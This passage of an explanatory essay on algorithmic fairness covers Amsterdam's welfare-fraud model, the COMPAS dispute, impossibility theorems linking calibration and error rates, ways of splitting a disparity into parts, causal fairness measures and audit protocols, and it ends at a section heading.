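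The estimates depend on what Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption, that defendants who looked alike in the data received different scores for reasons unrelated to their time in jail. The simulation also leaves out the victims of crime, who would benefit from perfect prediction. It shows that a fairness measure can improve while inequality grows, but a court would still have to decide how much each matters.

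### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to build a fair system with most of these criticisms in mind. In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam's welfare department hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors by using a model, called Smart Check, to choose which benefit applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants at home, and according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong.

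Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. In 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications and had staff recheck those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model.

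| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the third because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. This is a reasonable aim, but the measure divides by everyone in a group, including people whose applications contain errors. A group with few correct applications can therefore have a low figure even if the model flags all of those correct applications.

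On the chosen measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged. In response, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to others, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. The disparity almost disappeared, but the gap in the fourth measure grew. So did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

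The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organizations rarely do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the original model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants. Before the live pilot, the city stated in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

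The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Part of the reason was probably that the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the disparity had changed direction.

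The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports instead that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts contradict each other on performance, but the doubt about bias is understandable with so few applications. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 122 of 800 women and 100 of 800 men (invented numbers with the same 22% difference), chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

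In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. Applications went back to the caseworkers, though the city had measured disparities in their work and not corrected them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to the caseworkers was also a decision in favour of a biased process.

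The critics objected to more than bias. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates told the city to end the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the Eindhoven researcher Hilde Weerts recommends addressing the causes of discrimination instead of adding "some optimization on top". Equal error rates would not have resolved any of these concerns. But the city removed some variables in response to the council's objections and continued the project, stopping only when the pilot's figures left it unable to rule out discrimination.

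### What an outsider can check

People outside an organization can often check its model only by comparing error rates. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that Dutch authorities kept nearly all such systems closed to journalists and researchers, citing privacy and intellectual property. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, had to file information requests with ten municipalities to obtain their impact assessments and bias analyses.

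Amsterdam was unusually open, but it could not legally hand over individual applicants' records. Instead, the reporters wrote tests for the city to run, and the city returned the number of right and wrong decisions for each group. These counts are enough to calculate error rates, but not to tell whether officials treated a particular applicant properly. Outsiders also have to trust the counts, since the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

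Public attention to disparities has also led organizations to change their systems. Narayanan himself notes that Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, Amazon abandoned its résumé software, and British police changed a risk tool after concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. He thinks none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. Rotterdam is a less certain example. The Pulitzer Center article credits a 2023 investigation with forcing the city to suspend its system, but according to *rotterdam risk score*, the city used it only from 2017 to 2021.

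Narayanan accepts that fairness measures may point to discrimination in the wider system, so his disagreement with the people who use them is smaller than his title suggests. His complaint about hiring audits is also partly about which figures auditors collect. An audit that compares only selection rates, as the four-fifths rule does, needs no information about performance, so it can't show whether a tool works. To calculate error rates, an auditor has to find out which decisions were right. Amsterdam's counts showed that the model's mistakes were unevenly distributed across groups, and also that it was barely better than the caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

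## Whether a formal fairness criterion can settle the dispute

When Amsterdam reweighted its data to satisfy one measure of fairness, the gap on another measure grew. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed because of the same kind of conflict. ProPublica compared groups' error rates, while Northpointe compared how often a higher-risk score proved correct in each group. Both could be right about their numbers, because a score generally cannot be equal across groups on both measures when their base rates differ.

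### Why equal predictive values lead to unequal errors

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this with a formula that follows from the counts in a table like the invented court's. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. It contains *pN* people who have the outcome, and the model flags all of them except the share given by the false negative rate (FNR). The number of correct flags is therefore

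correct flags = *pN* × (1 − FNR)

If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong flags for every correct one:

wrong flags = *pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For the court's group A, this is (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.75, or 33.3%. For group B, it is (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.5, or 14.3%. Both match the table.

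If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value, their false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal unless the model makes no false positives. Equal positive predictive value means that the ratio of false positives to true positives is the same in both groups. If the false negative rates are also equal, the group with the higher base rate has more true positives for each actual negative, and therefore a higher false positive rate. This is arithmetic, so it applies to a judge's intuitive predictions as much as to software.

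In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. With those base rates, even if COMPAS had the same predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.63 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91. COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who had a new arrest (72% against 52%), which multiplies the ratio by 1.38, and its predictive value was slightly higher for Black defendants, which multiplies it by 0.85. Some imbalance was therefore unavoidable as long as predictive values stayed roughly equal, but the formula doesn't show that it had to be this large.

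Under this formula, a developer could keep predictive values equal and equalize only one kind of error. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS had the same predictive value and false positive rate for Black defendants as it has for white defendants, it would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, instead of 28%. Alternatively, a developer could let predictive values differ and equalize both error rates, perhaps with a separate cut-off for each group. Chouldechova thinks the second option may be better in some cases, because equalizing only one error rate can widen the gap in the other.

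She also calculated how a gap in error rates could affect sentencing. If a court jailed everyone with a high-risk score for a year and no one else, then among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences would differ by a year multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants in this group would serve about two and a half months more on average.

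### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's formula applies to yes-or-no marks, but many systems give a score with several levels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome.
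- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The last two conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. If 100 people have a score of 30%, their scores add up to 30, and calibration means that 30 of them have the outcome. Adding this up over all the scores shows that a group's average score equals its base rate. Write *x* for the average score of people without the outcome and *y* for the average score of people with it. Then

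(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

which rearranges to

*x* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

If both groups have the same *x* and *y* but different base rates, this can hold for both only when *y* is 1 and *x* is zero. Everyone with the outcome then has a score of 100% and everyone else a score of zero. The invented court's model is calibrated but far from perfect, so its averages have to differ between the groups. Among people with a new arrest, the average score is 50% in group A and 40% in group B. Among the rest, it is 33% in group A and 26% in group B.

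When base rates are equal, a score that gives everyone the base rate meets all three conditions, but it can't tell people apart. A more useful score can still fail them. Hedden's predictor had unequal averages even though his two rooms had equal base rates. Nobody can perfectly predict something like a new arrest within two years. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

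This conflict is older than machine learning. Calibration became a fairness criterion in educational testing in the 1960s, according to *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018). The paper also shows that training a model for low prediction error often makes it calibrated by group without a separate fairness constraint. Because a developer who only tries to predict well will often pass a calibration test and fail a comparison of error rates, passing the first is weak evidence that the developer took care over fairness. Failing the second is also weak evidence that the developer did anything unusual.

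### Adding demographic parity

An auditor can check demographic parity, meaning equal selection rates across groups, without knowing anyone's true outcome, which is useful when a bank has no repayment records for the people it turned away. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which proposed equalized odds, raises two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, perhaps because it has little data on the second, and still approve the same share of each. Second, if base rates differ, parity rules out even a perfect predictor, because a lender that approved exactly the people who will repay would approve a larger share of one group.

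Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. Write *t* for the share of people with the outcome whom the system selects, and *f* for the false positive rate. A group's selection rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (*t* − *f*)

The gap in selection rates is therefore zero only if base rates are equal or *t* equals *f*. If *t* equals *f*, people with the outcome are no more likely to be selected than anyone else, as in a lottery. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) proves this and illustrates it with a hypothetical bank that picks mortgage applications for closer review. Among the applicants, a third of the 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, compared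 with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers.

| Selection rule (experienced / young workers) | Share of reliable payers selected | Share of other applicants selected | Share of all applicants selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Equalized odds | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% |
| Demographic parity | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% | 30% / 30% |

Under the third rule, a young worker who won't repay on time is two and a half times as likely to pass as an experienced worker who won't. An auditor who saw only the last column would still approve that rule and question the second. Bargh and colleagues, at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, warn that Dutch studies of selection by public bodies often have only selection rates. They recommend that such studies at least look for signs that base rates differ.

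Demographic parity conflicts with calibration too. A group's calibrated scores average to its base rate, so two groups with different base rates can't have the same distribution of calibrated scores. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves versions of all three conflicts together. When base rates differ, an imperfect score that carries any information can satisfy at most one of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration, even if calibration requires only that a given score imply the same probability of the outcome in both groups.

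### What the compromises cost

Hardt and colleagues show how to achieve equalized odds by adjusting an existing model's decisions, using a separate threshold for each group and sometimes an element of chance. The invented court has only two marks, so it would have to change some of them at random. The most accurate adjustment is to treat a quarter of the people marked high-risk in A as low-risk, and one in eight of those marked low-risk in B as high-risk.

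| | Group A, before | Group A, after | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 33.3% | 25% | 14.3% | 25% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 43.8% | 50% | 43.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 60% | 49% |
| Share of marks that prove correct | 70% | 67.5% | 75% | 69.4% |

The error rates are now equal, but the marks are less accurate in both groups, and a harmless member of B is more likely than before to get a high-risk mark. Two people in A with the same record can get different treatment by chance, and the court has to take group membership into account. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in making the decision-maker bear the burden of poor predictions, because it then has a reason to collect better data. They also offer a weaker requirement, equal opportunity, which equalizes only the share of deserving people, such as borrowers who would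 repay, who get the benefit. With a finely graded score, equal opportunity needs separate thresholds but no randomness.

The adjusted court also comes close to demographic parity, marking 37.5% of A and 34.4% of B as high-risk, a gap of about three points. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that the court can't get any closer without losing information. For any decision rule, the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by *t* − *f*. Here that is 10 points × 0.31, or about three points. Requiring both equal selection rates and equal error rates therefore loses little information when base rates are close and much more when they are far apart.

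Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, combine equalized odds with calibration by requiring the scores to be calibrated and only the decisions, made by applying a single cut-off to those scores, to have equal error rates. The court can do this with its adjusted marks. In A, the police rearrest 60% of the people the court now treats as high-risk and 28% of the others. In B, they rearrest 49% and 20%. If the court scores each person by the rearrest rate among people in the same group with the same adjusted mark, the scores are calibrated, and a cut-off of 40% for both groups reproduces the decisions with equal error rates.

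This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, because the two groups' predictive values and average scores still differ. The scores are calibrated, but that means rather little here. No member of A now has the same score as any member of B, so a judge never sees people from both groups with equal scores. The method also depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, the court could equalize error rates and keep the scores calibrated only by marking nobody as high-risk.

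The method has more room to work with real data, which contain more than two marks. Reich and Vijaykumar applied it to the Broward County scores with a cut-off of 54%, and it removed the racial gaps in error rates while preserving calibration. They also simulated a lender, using an American household survey to predict who would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility payments. With all the data and no adjustment, the lender approved 79.5% of reliable payers with higher education and 66.1% of those without. With adjusted scores, it approved 72.7% in both groups, at a small cost to the lender. The common practice of removing sensitive information from the data instead lowered the approval rates to 60.3% and 51.8% and cost the lender considerably more.

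A developer can't fully achieve both calibration and the equal average scores of the Kleinberg theorem. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a calibrated model can still equalize one kind of error across groups, or one weighted sum of both kinds. If the developer can't improve predictions for the group with the worse errors, the best available method is to make the other group's predictions worse by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members with that group's base rate.

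In the invented court, people with a new arrest have an average score of 50% in A and 40% in B. To bring A's average down to 40%, the method would have to give every member of A the same score. It couldn't equalize the averages for people without a new arrest, because giving everyone in B the base rate would raise B's average only from 26% to 30%, still short of A's 33%. Pleiss and colleagues call their method unsatisfactory because most practitioners would object to discarding information about randomly chosen people. They suggest it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

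### How much room a margin of error leaves

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are more optimistic because they think practitioners rarely need exact equality. When they allowed false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values to differ between groups by up to five percentage points, they found many combinations that satisfy all three requirements when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes by 20.

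They then tested the idea on five datasets, covering school results, loans, diabetes and the American census bureau's community survey. They checked whether any set of people of a given size would satisfy all three requirements if 70% of those selected had the outcome. Of 32 combinations of an outcome and a grouping, such as loan default and sex, three had no solution at any size. Solutions were easier to find when base rates were close to 50%. For example, long commutes by race had many solutions, with base rates that differed by up to 21 points. A Ukrainian school test in German had none, with rates of 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones.

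These results show that suitable sets of people exist, but not that a model could find them. The search procedure used everyone's actual outcome, while a court has to choose based on what it knows before trial. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such a model. Their margin is also easier to meet when a system selects few people. False positive rates of 1% and 5% would fall within it, even though the second is five times the first.

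Even so, their work weakens a common defence of large disparities. The base rates in ProPublica's file differed by 12 percentage points, and the false positive rates by 21. The theorems show why the gaps can't all be zero, but a developer who cites them still has to explain why it couldn't make the false positive gap smaller, and what trade-offs that would involve.

### No finite checklist is enough

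Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can certify that a model is fair, even if base rates are equal and the model passes every test on the list. So if no single criterion can settle the dispute, a regulator can't solve the problem by requiring a developer's model to meet a long list of them.

Suppose half the defendants in one group are 20 years old and half are 40, while everyone in another group is 30. A risk score that falls steadily with age has the same average in both groups, so it passes a test of equal averages. But a court that detains everyone under 25 would detain half of the first group and none of the second. Adding a test for that threshold would catch this case, but groups could pass both tests and still differ in some other way.

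The general proof represents the difference between the two groups' data as a vector *δ*, and each criterion as a vector *v*. A model passes a criterion when

*v* · *δ* = 0

meaning that the two vectors are at right angles. If the groups' data differ at all, *δ* is not zero. One can then use *δ* itself as a new criterion, and the model fails it because *δ* · *δ* is greater than zero, however many other tests it has passed.

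The theorem sets a very high standard for fairness because it counts any difference between the groups' data as a possible source of unfairness. The criterion a model fails might compare something nobody cares about. Matsui Smola and Smola also point out that a limited family of criteria can be checked completely. For instance, ten tests cover every weighted sum of ten features. More tests reduce the largest difference that could remain, and in the COMPAS data, the two most informative tests left a difference too small to measure. The theorem means a vendor can't present a completed checklist as proof of fairness, but it gives no reason to expect a serious hidden disparity in every model that passes a well-chosen checklist.

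### From a failed criterion to a charge of bias

When base rates differ, every imperfect score fails some reasonable criterion. A failure therefore doesn't prove bias by itself. If it did, every such score would be biased, and so would the judgments of any human who replaced it. A critic or company that chooses the criterion after seeing the results can condemn or clear almost any system. The redlining bank, for example, could clear its system by pointing to its calibrated scores.

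Some criteria can still be more relevant than others. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately don't recommend one, and the reasons for choosing have to come from what the system is for. If a court's scores are not calibrated by race, a judge has an incentive to read the same score differently for Black and white defendants. If a school uses a model to offer tutoring, it has more reason to worry about struggling pupils whom the model misses than about extra lessons for pupils who would have passed anyway. Someone who thinks wrongful detention is the gravest mistake a court can make may reasonably object to unequal false positive rates. The theorems show that removing them would make something else unequal, but not that this would be worse.

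Formal fairness criteria also take the recorded outcomes as given. Chouldechova warns that her analysis treats new arrests as reoffending, although American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in the year she cites. But the claim that unequal error rates are inevitable depends on a real difference in base rates. In the version of the invented court where the police miss a quarter of B's offenders, the true base rates are equal. The theorems therefore don't require unequal error rates, yet a large gap remains. A developer who blames such a gap on base rates has to show that the groups behave differently, not only that their police records differ.

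Hardt and colleagues prove that, even with perfect records, no test based only on outcomes, predictions and group membership can distinguish between certain situations that people might judge very differently. For example, two courts could have identical tables of marks and arrests, even though one bases its marks on past convictions and the other adds points for belonging to group A. Every criterion discussed here would give the same result for both courts, so telling them apart requires knowing how each model calculates its marks.

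## How to separate a model's contribution from differences that existed before it

An investigator who has a model, its training data and its designers' notes can change one of the designers' choices, retrain the model and measure how the gap in outcomes between groups changes. In principle, this lets her separate the part of the gap that the designers added from the part that already existed.

### A gap in four parts

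Kleinberg and colleagues set out such a division in the appendix to *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. Suppose a data-entry company scores job applicants from 0 to 100, half of them men and half women, and the men's average is 25 points higher. For any quantity *v*, write D(*v*) for its average among the men minus its average among the women. The division uses four quantities:

- *f* is how productive an applicant would really be.
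- *g* is the outcome that the designers chose to represent productivity, in this case hours spent at the desk.
- *h*(*r*) is the best possible prediction of *g* from *r*, the inputs that the designers collected.
- *t*(*r*) is the score that the trained model gives.

The gap in scores is then

D(*t*(*r*)) = D(*f*) + [D(*g*) − D(*f*)] + [D(*h*(*r*)) − D(*g*)] + [D(*t*(*r*)) − D(*h*(*r*))]

| | Men's average | Women's average | Gap | Added at this step |
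|---|---|---|---|---|
| True productivity, *f* | 60 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Hours at the desk, *g* | 62 | 44 | 18 | 8 |
| Best prediction from the inputs, *h*(*r*) | 64 | 42 | 22 | 4 |
| The model's score, *t*(*r*) | 65 | 40 | 25 | 3 |

The first 10 points are a difference in real productivity, perhaps because earlier employers gave men more chances to gain experience. Kleinberg and colleagues call this structural disadvantage. Choosing desk hours as the outcome adds eight points, because women do more childcare and so spend less time at work. The inputs add four, because they include ratings from past managers who underrated women, and the model can't correct for this without being given applicants' sex. Training adds the last three, because the company has employed few women and so has little data on them. The company's choices therefore account for 15 of the 25 points.

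The parts always add up to the total gap, because each intermediate gap is added once and subtracted once. Any of the last three parts can be negative, so a model's 10-point gap might match the true difference only because one choice adds eight points and another removes eight.

An investigator can estimate some of these parts by experiment. To test the choice of outcome, she can retrain the model to predict the amount of data entered instead of hours. To test the training, she can run her own training procedure on the same records and see whether the resulting model predicts much better than the company's. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest running the company's procedure on artificial data in which Black applicants are the more productive group. If the resulting model still favors white applicants, something in the procedure disadvantages Black applicants.

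*f* is hard to determine because nobody has a record of true productivity, and people may disagree about what it consists of. If the company's clients telephone all day, it may value having someone at the desk. Then *f* is the same as *g*, the prior difference is 18 points, and the company's choices add only seven. If it cares only about accuracy, and men and women are equally accurate, the prior difference is zero and the company's choices produce all 25 points. The applicants and their scores are identical in both cases. We can't tell from the arithmetic which objective is right, though other evidence can make a company's answer more or less believable. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a firm claiming to value attendance above all will look dishonest if its performance reviews and promotions have never depended on attendance.

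Some lenders treat their own records as the correct baseline. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who work in or around American lending. One was a lawyer whose institution compares the default rates a model predicts for each group with the rates in its past data, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't widen the historical gap. At the data-entry company, the same check would detect the seven points of added disparity but miss the eight that come from the choice of outcome.

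This subtraction can also mislead because it uses average scores, which can hide a large effect on decisions. The redlining bank described earlier predicted an average default risk of 18% for Black applicants and 12% for white applicants, whether it scored people by neighbourhood or by income. By this measure, choosing neighbourhood as the input added nothing to the gap. But the gap in approval rates was 60 percentage points with the neighbourhood score and 24 with the income score, so an investigator should apply the subtraction to approval rates as well as scores.

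A company can be responsible for differences that existed before its model. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a workplace where hostility toward women makes them less productive than they would be elsewhere. Their lower productivity is real and existed before the model, so it counts as structural, even though the employer caused it and could end it.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

The four-part sum does not break down the prior difference. Causal methods try to trace how belonging to a group leads to a worse result. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where a 1975 study found that the admission rate for men was 14 percentage points higher than for women. Applicants choose a department, and both their sex and the department may affect the decision.

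Two hypothetical universities show why the route matters. At both, 70% of men and 30% of women apply to the sciences, and everyone else applies to the humanities.

| Admission rate (men / women) | University 1 | University 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sciences | 55% / 55% | 50.5% / 44.5% |
| Humanities | 20% / 20% | 30.5% / 24.5% |
| All applicants | 44.5% / 30.5% | 44.5% / 30.5% |
| Direct effect of sex | 0 points | 6 points |
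| Indirect effect through department | 14 points | 8 points |

The direct effect is the change in a woman's chance of admission if staff had read the same application to the same department from a man. The indirect effect is the change that comes from men's and women's different choices of department. A third kind, the spurious effect, arises when something else influences both group membership and the result. For example, the region where people grow up may affect both their religion and the jobs open to them, so two religious groups could repay loans at different rates although religion has no effect on repayment. In simple cases like these universities,

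observed gap = direct effect + indirect effect + spurious effect

A university could not tell from its overall admission rates alone which of the two cases it was in. It could also remove the overall gap while still favouring men. If University 2 made the humanities 15 points easier to enter than the sciences, it would admit men and women at the same rate, but staff in both departments would still favour men by six points. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training a model to have no overall gap is almost never enough to produce the intended causal effects.

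Even the figures for each department don't reveal the cause. In University 2, the men in each department might have had better test scores, and staff might have judged everyone by those scores. The six points would then be an indirect effect, although every figure in the table would be the same. "Direct" therefore only means "not through anything in the causal model", and investigators need a reason from outside the data to believe that it includes the variables that matter.

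Counterfactual fairness, a related standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, concerns individuals. *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024) describes it, for sex, as comparing the outcome if a person is female with the outcome if the person is not. Anything the person's sex has influenced may change too. University 1 fails this test because some of the women it rejected would have applied to the sciences and been admitted if they had been men, even though its staff treat men and women alike within each department.

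Whether University 1 has done anything wrong depends on why women apply to the humanities. Many people would accept the result if women simply prefer the humanities, but few would if science lecturers have been telling them not to apply. A causal diagram can show that the path exists, but someone still has to decide whether the university may rely on it. The individual test is also harder to carry out. *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains that finer comparisons are less likely to be calculable from observed data without added assumptions.

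Such results are easy to misread. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) analyses Adult, a set of American census records that researchers often use to test methods. Women in it were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the analysis attributes about 16 of those points to the direct effect of gender. That direct effect includes every path that the causal model leaves out, such as career breaks, which the census records don't cover. Income also depends on many people's decisions, so the 16 points don't measure underpayment by employers.

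### Whether anyone can switch race

Causal measures assume that one can change a person's race or sex while everything else about them stays the same, or changes only along the paths drawn in a diagram. Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption. A causal model has to be modular, meaning that one can alter a single mechanism without altering the others, and they argue that social categories don't work like that. They think that being steered towards some subjects and away from others is part of what it is to be a woman in a particular society, not a separate effect of being one. If so, it is confused to ask what sex contributes once department is held fixed, because holding department fixed removes part of what sex is.

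The effect of race is hard to estimate even for people who don't accept that argument. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) points out that a child's race at birth is correlated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. The child's race didn't cause those things, so a comparison of Black and white children mixes the effect of race with the effects of family background. Using the parents' race instead leads to the same problem, because it is correlated with the same features of the families they were born into.

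One reply is that experimenters can vary how others perceive someone's race. Several well-known studies have done this by sending employers identical résumés under names that suggest different races. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), by Kasirzadeh and Smart, reports this reply and objects that people don't agree on what perceiving race involves. The objection is weaker against tests of software. An investigator can change the name or the entry for race in a file, run the model again and compare the two scores. This reliably shows whether the model responds to that entry. It doesn't show whether the model responds to inputs correlated with race, so the redlining bank, which never asked about race, would pass the test.

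Other replies change the comparison. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) accepts that sex and race shape apparently neutral facts about people. Suppose a bank rejects a woman for a loan. The usual test compares her with men who have the same income, while the proposed test estimates what her income would have been if she were a man and compares her with men who have that higher income. The paper calls this "fairness given the difference", a label taken from a remark by Kohler-Hausmann. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) instead uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep the causal laws fixed and ask how earlier circumstances would have had to differ. This method doesn't have to assume that a category such as sex or race can change by itself.

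Both are better than comparing a woman with an otherwise identical man. But the first still needs a causal model to predict the woman's income as a man, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that such models make sense. The second answers a somewhat different question, about people with different histories. The objection seems strong enough that nobody should present a figure such as 16 points as the amount that gender itself contributes. It does not affect the experiment with the altered file.

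### What to do when the causes are uncertain

Even people comfortable with causal models have to decide which one is right. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) applied three procedures that infer causal diagrams from data to the same features of the Adult records. Paths that matter for fairness appeared, disappeared or remained unresolved depending on the procedure. The 16-point direct effect comes from these records too, and it holds only if its diagram is correct.

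Zanna and colleagues separate several kinds of uncertainty. An important cause may be missing from the data, or nobody may know which of two variables influences the other. Better data and expert knowledge can sometimes help with these problems. People may also agree that a causal path exists but disagree about whether it is acceptable. One analyst may regard education as a legitimate qualification, while another sees it as a record of past disadvantage. They propose that auditors list their assumptions and omissions on a "Causal Card", report whether their findings hold under a different model, and accept "undetermined" as a proper result. They also ask institutions to match the strength of their response to the strength of the evidence. These proposals are sensible, but a company could also use "undetermined" to avoid admitting bias.

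A different approach is to agree in advance on what a fair result would look like, and measure the distance from it. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, imagine that each applicant has a decision they deserve, given their actions, efforts or abilities. They call it the desert decision. Nobody observes it, and they define the degree of unfairness as the probability that the actual decision differs from it:

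*θ* = P(actual decision ≠ deserved decision)

Estimating *θ* requires several assumptions. Among people with the same relevant characteristics, the deserved decision must not depend on group membership. Nobody in the disadvantaged group may receive a favourable decision they don't deserve, and nobody in the advantaged group may be denied one they do deserve. The data must also contain a characteristic that helps to predict the deserved decision but does not affect how unfairness operates.

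The second assumption fixes the direction of any bias before the analysis starts, so the method can estimate the amount of unfairness but can't provide independent evidence of which group it harms. Zhang and colleagues think the assumption is often a reasonable approximation, and they offer ways to test how much the results depend on it. Under the first assumption, if income is a relevant characteristic, a person whose income is low because of past discrimination deserves the same refusal as anyone else with that income.

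Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, ask regulators to declare a "fair world" before anyone examines the outcomes. They address decisions in areas such as credit and policing, where results vary from place to place. Some of that variation may be legitimate, for instance because local job markets differ. But members of a protected group often live in the same areas, so legitimate variation and discrimination can be mistaken for each other.

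In one audit protocol, the regulator first declares which characteristics make two people comparable and over how short a distance a fair system's results may vary. If the regulator allows only broad differences across a city, the auditor will mistake harmless local clusters for bias, but if differences from street to street are allowed, the auditor will miss real discrimination. More data can't remove this trade-off. The auditor next looks at pairs of comparable people from areas with different shares of the protected group, and measures the tendency for the person from the area with the larger share to get the worse result. Finally, the auditor simulates a fair system, as the regulator defined it, in the same city to see how large a disparity chance alone would produce.

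Jafta and colleagues tested this on simulated cities, where they knew which systems were fair. They aimed to flag no more than 5% of the fair systems as unfair.

| Audit method | Fair systems wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Fair world with no legitimate local variation | 15.9% |
| Threshold borrowed from another population | up to 21.0% |
| Threshold set for the population audited | 3.4% to 6.2% |

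Setting the threshold separately for each population nearly solved the problem of false accusations, but the audit detected only 22.4% of unfair systems, compared with 27.4% under a borrowed threshold, so a system that passes may still be unfair. The protocol's larger benefit is that the regulator must choose the fair world before seeing the results, which prevents it from picking one that gives the verdict it wants.

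### Looking for an equally good model with a smaller gap

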